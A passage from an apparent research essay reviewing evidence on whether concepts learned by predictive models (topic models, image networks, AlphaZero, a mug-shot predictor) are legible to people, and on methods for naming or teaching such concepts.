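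In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether the topic models that predicted best also had the topics that made the most sense to people. They fitted three kinds of model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The models differ mainly in what they assume about how topics mix. The correlated topic model allows for topics that often appear together, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats topics as nearly independent, and probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) assumes nothing about the mixture.

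In the word-intrusion test, participants saw a topic's five most probable words plus a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and had to pick out the added word. This is easy for "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". It was hard for a topic whose own words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", where seven out of eight people wrongly picked "taxis".

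The correlated topic model generally predicted best. With 150 topics, it gave the words that appeared in held-out Wikipedia articles an average rank of 852 out of 15,273, compared with 930 for LDA and 945 for pLSI. But people found the intruder least often in its topics, and most often in LDA's. When Chang and colleagues plotted intrusion scores against held-out likelihood, the scores tended to fall as likelihood rose. The correlated topic model also did worst in a second test, in which people saw the start of an article with four topics and had to pick the topic that didn't belong.

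The result is good evidence that better prediction doesn't guarantee clearer topics, but weaker evidence that it makes them less clear. The correlated topic model had the best average rank in five of six comparisons but the highest likelihood in only three. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the test may have been harder for this model, since an intruder could come from a closely related topic. Part of the downward trend probably comes from the number of topics. Models with more topics predicted better, but their topics were finer and may have been harder to tell apart.

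### Counting units that match human concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found a more encouraging pattern for image networks. They studied single units, each of which produces a map of how strongly it responds to each part of a picture. They compared these maps with pictures in which the regions showing more than a thousand concepts, such as a lamp, a leg or a striped texture, were already marked.

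For each unit, they kept only the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured how well those places matched each concept:

overlap score = area in both the unit's regions and the concept's regions / area in either

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04, which is a low bar. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000, and the two overlap on 200. The score is 200 / 2,800, or 0.07, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 80% of the area it picks out isn't lamps. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the order of the networks.

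*Network Dissection* (2017) scored a layer by the number of different concepts for which it had a detector. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which was the oldest and least accurate of the four. The study also used features from many networks to recognise human actions in photographs, a task the networks hadn't trained on. Networks with more object detectors tended to be more accurate on this task. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that interpretability is relevant to how well a network's features generalise.

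However, the networks formed two clusters, one trained with labels and one without. Labels may have produced both the detectors and the accuracy, which would create a correlation even if neither affected the other. Networks with more detectors were also not always more accurate. A ResNet trained on objects was the best at recognising actions, though a ResNet trained on scenes had more object detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised one network's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced its number of detectors.

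### Asking people, and then a program

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested interpretability with human participants instead of a list of concepts. They chose nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and drew 84 units at random from each. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

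The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all of them, and their scores were unrelated to the networks' accuracy. People did slightly worse with the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer (ViT) designs than with GoogLeNet. When the 18 example pictures were synthetic images made to activate or suppress the unit, people did worse overall, and their scores tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose.

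Even the 80% depends on extreme examples. In the main experiment, the two new pictures were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme pictures, and scores dropped sharply. With synthetic examples, scores fell almost to chance.

Nine networks are too few to detect a moderate relation, and people are expensive. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two pictures look. Call the strongly activating new picture q⁺ and the weakly activating one q⁻. For each of them, the program calculates d, its average similarity to the strong examples minus its average similarity to the weak ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

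p = σ(α · (d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to a small share of the human results. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

The program's scores agree closely with people's, with a correlation of 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units, about as high as the noise in the human results allowed. In a further test on two networks, 236 new participants did best on the units the program had rated easiest and worst on those it had rated hardest.

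They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less legible units, with a correlation of about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in legibility between networks. During the training of one network, a ResNet-50, the average legibility score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training pictures, then declined while accuracy continued to improve. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns colours and simple shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex features.

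### Why the measurements disagree

The two approaches rank some networks in opposite orders. Bau and colleagues rank ResNet above GoogLeNet, whereas the program ranks GoogLeNet above all 834 other networks. One likely reason is that Bau and colleagues counted concepts per layer, while the later studies averaged over units. A layer with more units can match more concepts without any unit becoming clearer. When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the layer gained many detectors, though the network's accuracy was half a point lower.

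The interpretability measures also differ in which units score well. A unit that responds to wet pavement would score badly in *Network Dissection* if "wet pavement" wasn't in the collection, even though people might recognise it at once. A unit that responds to green pictures would be easy for people in the two-choice task. Bau and colleagues also measured accuracy on a new task, while the later studies measured it on ImageNet.

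In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used a control to show a further problem with the two-choice task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, which should reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT, evidently by ruling out the picture that resembled the weak examples. In the 2023 study, the ResNet had scored 83% and the ViT 80%. The ResNet is therefore 23 points above its new baseline and the ViT about 27, which puts the ViT ahead. The automated score imitates the same task, including the weak examples, so it may have the same bias.

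### Newer networks

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut and used them on six vision transformers. They took features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units and chose those that contributed most to the networks' predictions. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the responsible regions highlighted. They either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

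| Network | Trained on | Click score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
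| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The four networks at the bottom of the table are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and reuse for many tasks. All four were more accurate on ImageNet than the two networks trained on labelled pictures, but less legible than ViT-B, which is the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they understood worst by both measures in the table.

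Colin and colleagues conclude that legibility and performance are largely unrelated. I think six networks are too few to support that conclusion. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not significant, but with six networks a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to reach significance. By a rough calculation, the true value could be anywhere from −0.9 to 0.5, so a strong positive relation looks unlikely. The estimate is close to the −0.5 from the 835 networks, so both studies may well reflect the same moderate decline.

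The test may also favour networks trained on labels. It used ImageNet pictures and features that matter for predicting ImageNet's classes. A network trained to separate labelled categories may use more of its features to represent familiar objects.

Two other properties predicted legibility better than accuracy did. The click scores had a correlation of 0.91 with how tightly a feature's activation was concentrated in one part of the picture, and 0.84 with whether the network grouped things into broad categories as people do. DINOv3's training encourages local features, which may be why people understood it better than DINOv2. But in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between concentrated activation and legibility among single units, so the link may hold only between networks or only for features from sparse autoencoders.

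These studies cover topic models and image networks. Language models learn from different data and may not follow the same pattern.

### Patterns that people cannot see

One possible reason for a negative relation is that pictures contain information that a network can use but people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, using adversarial examples, which are pictures changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them.

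Let a feature f assign a number to each picture x, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the most damaging small change δ:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class by changing a picture invisibly. Suppose y is the label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the feature's value. If y · f(x) averages 0.3 and an invisible change can lower it by 1, an attacker can bring the average down to −0.7.

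To find out whether such features predict labels on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled.

1. They took a picture, for example of a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
2. They changed the picture very slightly, until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled the changed picture "cat" and added it to the new training set.
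4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

If the changes were meaningless, the new network would learn nothing useful about real cats. These are its accuracies on ordinary pictures:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
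| Changed pictures, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog might have the label "cat", so a network could fit the training set perfectly by recognising dogs and answering "cat". It would then be wrong about every ordinary dog. But the new network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned from the invisible changes even though a visible pattern was available.

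A learned concept could rely on a pattern of this kind. It would then improve accuracy on new pictures, but nobody could recognise it by looking. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model relies on such features. The experiment shows that these features can support a good deal of accuracy, but not how much an ordinary network depends on them.

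Later work has narrowed the claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained different kinds of model on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained with labels kept 64.5% of its normal accuracy with non-robust features, while a diffusion model, which learns by restoring noisy pictures, kept only 14.1%. With robust features, the network kept 88.0% and the diffusion model 86.1%. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one way of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from others that exploit blind spots in one particular network. Under both results, invisible patterns can still raise accuracy on the task a network was trained for.

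The work by Li and colleagues suggests that success across many tasks could be better evidence of legibility than accuracy on one task, which would fit the positive correlation in *Network Dissection*. But foundation models are evidence against this, since they work well on many tasks and people still found them harder to understand than ViT-B.

### Olah's conjecture

The relation might also change direction as models improve. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reported a conjecture by Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah expected legibility to fall, rise and fall again:

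- Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read.
- Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, and they use confused approximations instead.
- Still stronger models have room for the full concepts, so their features become clearer, up to about human-level performance.
- Beyond that, models develop concepts that are just as precise but increasingly alien to people.

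Olah's example of interpretability rising with accuracy was that InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) is more interpretable than AlexNet. Olah commented that the post was "a pretty accurate description" of these views, and added that people might be able to learn some of the alien concepts with enough effort. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post a year later, thought the evidence was weak. Image networks seem to use concepts close to human ones, but those concepts are hard to reason about with confidence without knowing how a network builds them. Filan also pointed out that a system can use simple concepts that are hard to recover from its internal parts, as neuroscientists find with human brains.

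The later measurements fit parts of the conjecture. *Network Dissection* found clearer units in GoogLeNet than in AlexNet. Among the 835 networks, GoogLeNet is the most legible, and more accurate networks tend to be less legible. If this is the final decline Olah predicted, it began as early as GoogLeNet, which made many more mistakes on ImageNet than its successors. But the decline could instead occur because stronger networks spread each concept over many units, which makes single units harder to read even if the concepts themselves are clear. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to avoid this problem and still found foundation models less legible than ViT-B. They suggest that these models may have developed "superhuman" features, much as Olah predicted, though they didn't test whether people could learn to recognise them.

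### From many networks to one set of concepts

Even if accuracy and legibility were strongly correlated across networks, we could infer little from this about a particular set of concepts, because legibility varies far more within networks than between them. The 835 networks' average automated scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Within GoogLeNet alone, the 42 hardest units the researchers selected averaged 0.63 and the 42 easiest averaged 0.99, so a concept set drawn from an accurate network could consist of either kind.

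Networks also differ in their training data, design and size, any of which could affect both accuracy and legibility. A correlation across networks therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone replaced one network's learned concepts with human-defined ones and changed nothing else. The comparisons also involve only learned features, so a rule that held among them might not apply to human-defined concepts.

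Bau and colleagues came closest to changing only the concepts. They rotated the 256 units of one AlexNet layer, replacing each unit with a random mixture of all 256 in a way that the next layer could reverse exactly. The rotated network made the same predictions, so its accuracy couldn't change, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. It fell by less with smaller rotations, so networks with the same accuracy varied in legibility, as in the example of the eight species and their summed traits.

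## Can concepts that predict well be made legible or taught?

Most people can't recognise telangiectasia in a photograph until someone shows them examples, but dermatologists find it a clear and useful concept. A learned concept that nobody recognises at first might also become clear with teaching. If so, studies that show people a handful of pictures and no explanation could underestimate how legible learned concepts can become.

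The best evidence that predictive concepts can be made legible or taught comes from two studies. One taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from a computer program, and the other asked people to name what an algorithm had learned about judges. Both had some success, but each started with a system that already performed well and needed further work to make its concepts usable, and further tests to check the result.

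### Finding concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while its search procedure explores how the game might continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in the network that could explain the program's plans.

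They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one of them 75 rating points stronger, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rated as worse. They represented a concept as a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the line

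Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at the same step of the chosen line and a worse line, respectively. The concept is therefore at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the alternatives. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can meet these conditions, so Schut and colleagues took the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which pushes most entries to zero. They also added worse lines that branched off later to narrow the choice further.

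*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports tests of the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For a collection of strategic themes, the vectors met their conditions in about 92% of new cases. Strengthening a theme's vector inside the network also helped the network solve puzzles on that theme. The method can therefore recover concepts people know, but the inequality does not require a new concept to make sense to anyone.

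### What the filters removed

Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn the candidate concepts before showing a minority of them to grandmasters. For each concept, they collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the concept explained AlphaZero's choice. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on others.

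Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student could match a level that AlphaZero reached after 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But this stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main patterns in the activations from each. They then measured how well each set of patterns could rebuild a concept's vector:

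novelty = error with patterns from human games − error with patterns from AlphaZero's games

The second filter kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of patterns used, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 passed both.

Every candidate concept distinguished a line AlphaZero preferred from lines it had rated as worse, so each was informative about the program's play, but fewer than 2% were suitable for teaching. This is a strong reason not to treat a concept's usefulness to a model as a sign that people could learn it.

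The other 98% were not necessarily incomprehensible. Schut and colleagues expected many candidates to be concepts people already know, or to apply to only one position. Some may have been excluded because no earlier version of AlphaZero was weak enough at them to serve as a student. A concept that failed the novelty filter might be easier to understand, since it resembles patterns in human games. A concept that passed both filters had been taught only to a network of the same design, which may learn differently from a person.

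### Teaching the grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw concept labels for the puzzles.

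| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before teaching and 47% afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would make it.

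In a puzzle for one concept the players had to learn, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before teaching and two afterwards.

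Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what this concept's puzzles had in common. They described the concept as using tactical threats to reach long-term goals, but warned that their descriptions might not capture its full depth. The study therefore suggests that people can learn to use a concept that nobody can yet define. This falls short of full legibility, because players were tested only on examples of concepts they had just studied and didn't have to recognise positions where a concept didn't apply.

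The study also had no comparison group. Players who had studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions might also have improved, just by learning to consider stranger moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. Their experiments with student networks lend the concern some support, because training on one concept's prototypes also improved the students' choices in random positions, though by less. On the other hand, the 2023 version notes that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may miss some of what they learned.

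### Naming what predicts a judge's decision

The chess study taught concepts through examples, without naming them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, instead asked people to put an algorithm's discovery into words. They studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. They trained a neural network to predict this decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. Because the network predicts what judges do, its success is not evidence about how defendants behave.

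Ludwig and Mullainathan compared the network with features that earlier research had linked to people's judgements: gender, age, race, skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. On 9,604 cases that the network hadn't trained on, these features explained 1.62% of the variation in judges' decisions, and the network explained 3.31%, about twice as much. Both figures are low because the decisions are hard to predict from a face. People who guessed which of two defendants a judge had jailed were right only 51.4% of the time.

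To find out what the network had learned, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a second model to generate realistic mug shots of people who don't exist. They then changed each face step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, while keeping it realistic. In one example, the predicted chance rose from 13% to 41%. The faces in each pair differ mainly in what affects the prediction, without the many irrelevant differences found between two real defendants.

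Participants looked at 50 such pairs, guessed which face had the higher prediction and learned after each guess whether they were right. They then described the difference in their own words. Ludwig and Mullainathan used outside participants because researchers might have projected their own ideas onto the faces. They had first tried the procedure on age, a concept everyone knows.

| What the altered faces differed in | Correct guesses | Most common description |
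|---|---|---|
| Age | 97.8% | Age or hair colour (81.5% of answers) |
| Predicted chance of jail | 67% after 30 pairs | How well-groomed the person is (nearly 40% of participants) |
| Predicted chance of jail, with grooming held roughly constant | – | How heavy the face is (about 22% of comments) |

Participants started close to chance on the second task, so they evidently learned something from the feedback. But they agreed on a name far less often than for age. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the network's prediction combines many features, and no single name could be right for all of them. For the third row, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new predictor on pairs of defendants with similar grooming, so that people would notice something else.

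### How much of the gain the names recovered

To check these names, Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people rate real mug shots for grooming and for heaviness of the face. Both ratings were related to the network's predictions, and judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced. The features they named also appeared to be new to people who work in criminal justice.

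But the two new names accounted for only part of what the network had learned. The known features and people's guesses together explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions, and adding the names raised this to 27%. Some of the remaining 73% may be noise unrelated to judges, so a fairer test is how well the names predict the decisions themselves. The known features alone explained 1.62% of the variation in judges' decisions, and the network explained 3.31%. The known features, guesses and names together explained 2.18%, so the names recovered at most a third of the network's lead over the known features.

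Even a familiar name can be hard to apply. When two people rated the same photograph for grooming, their ratings correlated at only 0.14, compared with 0.77 for skin tone and 0.74 for age. Ludwig and Mullainathan dealt with this by averaging about eleven ratings per photograph in the test set, but a single reader of an explanation can't do that.

The names also don't quite match the network's features. Ratings of facial heaviness still helped predict judges' decisions after accounting for the network's prediction, so they contained information the network had missed. People found "heavy-faced" with the network's help, and it is a useful concept, but it doesn't exactly describe something inside the network.

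Ludwig and Mullainathan could have repeated the procedure to find more names, but they acknowledge that it can't produce entirely new concepts, because people have to supply the names. The examples in the chess study could convey plans that have no name, but even the researchers were unsure how to describe those plans.

### Automatic names and new words

Movva and colleagues (2025) automated the naming step in HypotheSAEs, a method that proposes hypotheses about text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how it works:

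1. A sparse autoencoder turns each document into a short list of active features.
2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict an outcome.
3. A language model compares documents that activate a selected feature strongly with documents that don't activate it, and describes the difference in a sentence.

Suppose the documents are restaurant reviews and the outcome is the number of stars. The second step might select a feature that predicts low ratings, and the third might describe it as "mentions a long wait for food". A researcher can then decide whether the description is plausible and check it on other reviews.

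The second step picks features for how well they predict, whether or not anyone could describe them, and only the third step tries to make them readable. The third step leaves out documents that activate a feature weakly, so its descriptions may have the same problem as names based on the pictures that activate a feature most strongly.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation* changes the second step to account for variables the researcher already knows about. In the restaurant example, it could look for features that still predict the rating among restaurants with similar prices. This resembles holding grooming constant to find a second facial feature. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends following such searches with formal statistical tests. To test the description as well as the feature, someone would have to label new reviews using only the description "mentions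 a long wait for food" and check whether those labels predict the rating.

All these methods describe learned features in existing words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that existing words will not be enough, because people and machines have different concepts. It proposes coining new words for human concepts that machines should learn and machine concepts that people should learn. A good new word would be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

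Languages gain new words this way all the time, and "telangiectasia" was once new too. But a new word doesn't explain anything by itself. People would have to learn it from examples, as the grandmasters did, and then show that they could apply it correctly. Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these experiments show that a model can learn a word for a human concept, but not whether people can learn a word for a machine's concept.

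### When a missing concept makes familiar ones conflict

Naming and teaching unfamiliar concepts takes a lot of work, so it would help to know which ones are worth the effort. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) suggest looking for those that would resolve a conflict between concepts people already use.

Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The two distances then seem to contradict each other until the traveller adds a third concept, depth.

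To detect such conflicts, Parisini and colleagues compare two known concepts, A and B, with a feature C from a sparse autoencoder. They measure the similarity of each pair of directions in the network's activations, giving more weight to differences that affect the prediction. The three are in conflict, or "frustrated", when

sign of sim(A, B) ≠ sign of sim(A, C) × sim(B, C)

The two distances have a negative similarity because one rises as the other falls. Depth has a negative similarity to each distance, so the product of those two similarities is positive, the opposite sign from the similarity between the distances.

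In 600 simulated datasets, CBMs were less accurate, both overall and in their scores for the known concepts, when a hidden concept conflicted with the known ones than when it fitted with them. Black-box models did about equally well in both cases, so the conflict had not made the task harder. A black-box model's lead over a CBM might therefore sometimes come from a concept that people lack but could learn, and learning it might also make their existing concepts more reliable.

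Parisini and colleagues also tested the idea on real data. To tell gulls from terns in CUB, they first gave a CBM only "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", then added "solid wing pattern", which conflicts with the other two. To detect sarcastic headlines, they started with positive and negative sentiment, then added the missing concept, sentiment intensity. Adding the missing concept reduced the measured conflict in both tasks, though the differences were barely significant (p = 0.049).

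These tests were easier than a real search would be, because Parisini and colleagues had left out concepts they already knew. With an unfamiliar concept, their measure would identify a feature of the sparse autoencoder, and someone would still have to work out what that feature responds to. The study had no participants, so it doesn't show whether people would find a conflicting feature easier to understand than any other.

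### Building legibility into training

Developers can also encourage legibility while a model learns its concepts, as Yeh and colleagues did. This need not reduce accuracy if a readable set of concepts predicts as well as an unreadable one, as the single traits do in the eight-species example. Otherwise developers may have to give up some accuracy for clearer concepts, as Byrman and colleagues did with a small loss.

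Asking people to judge every concept during training would be slow, so developers might use a language model or a formula to score legibility instead. The concepts might then score well without becoming clearer to people. CBMs trained on CUB learned to predict wing labels from the birds' heads, and a model could learn similar shortcuts to a high legibility score. Developers would still need to test whether people understand the finished concepts, using examples held out from training.
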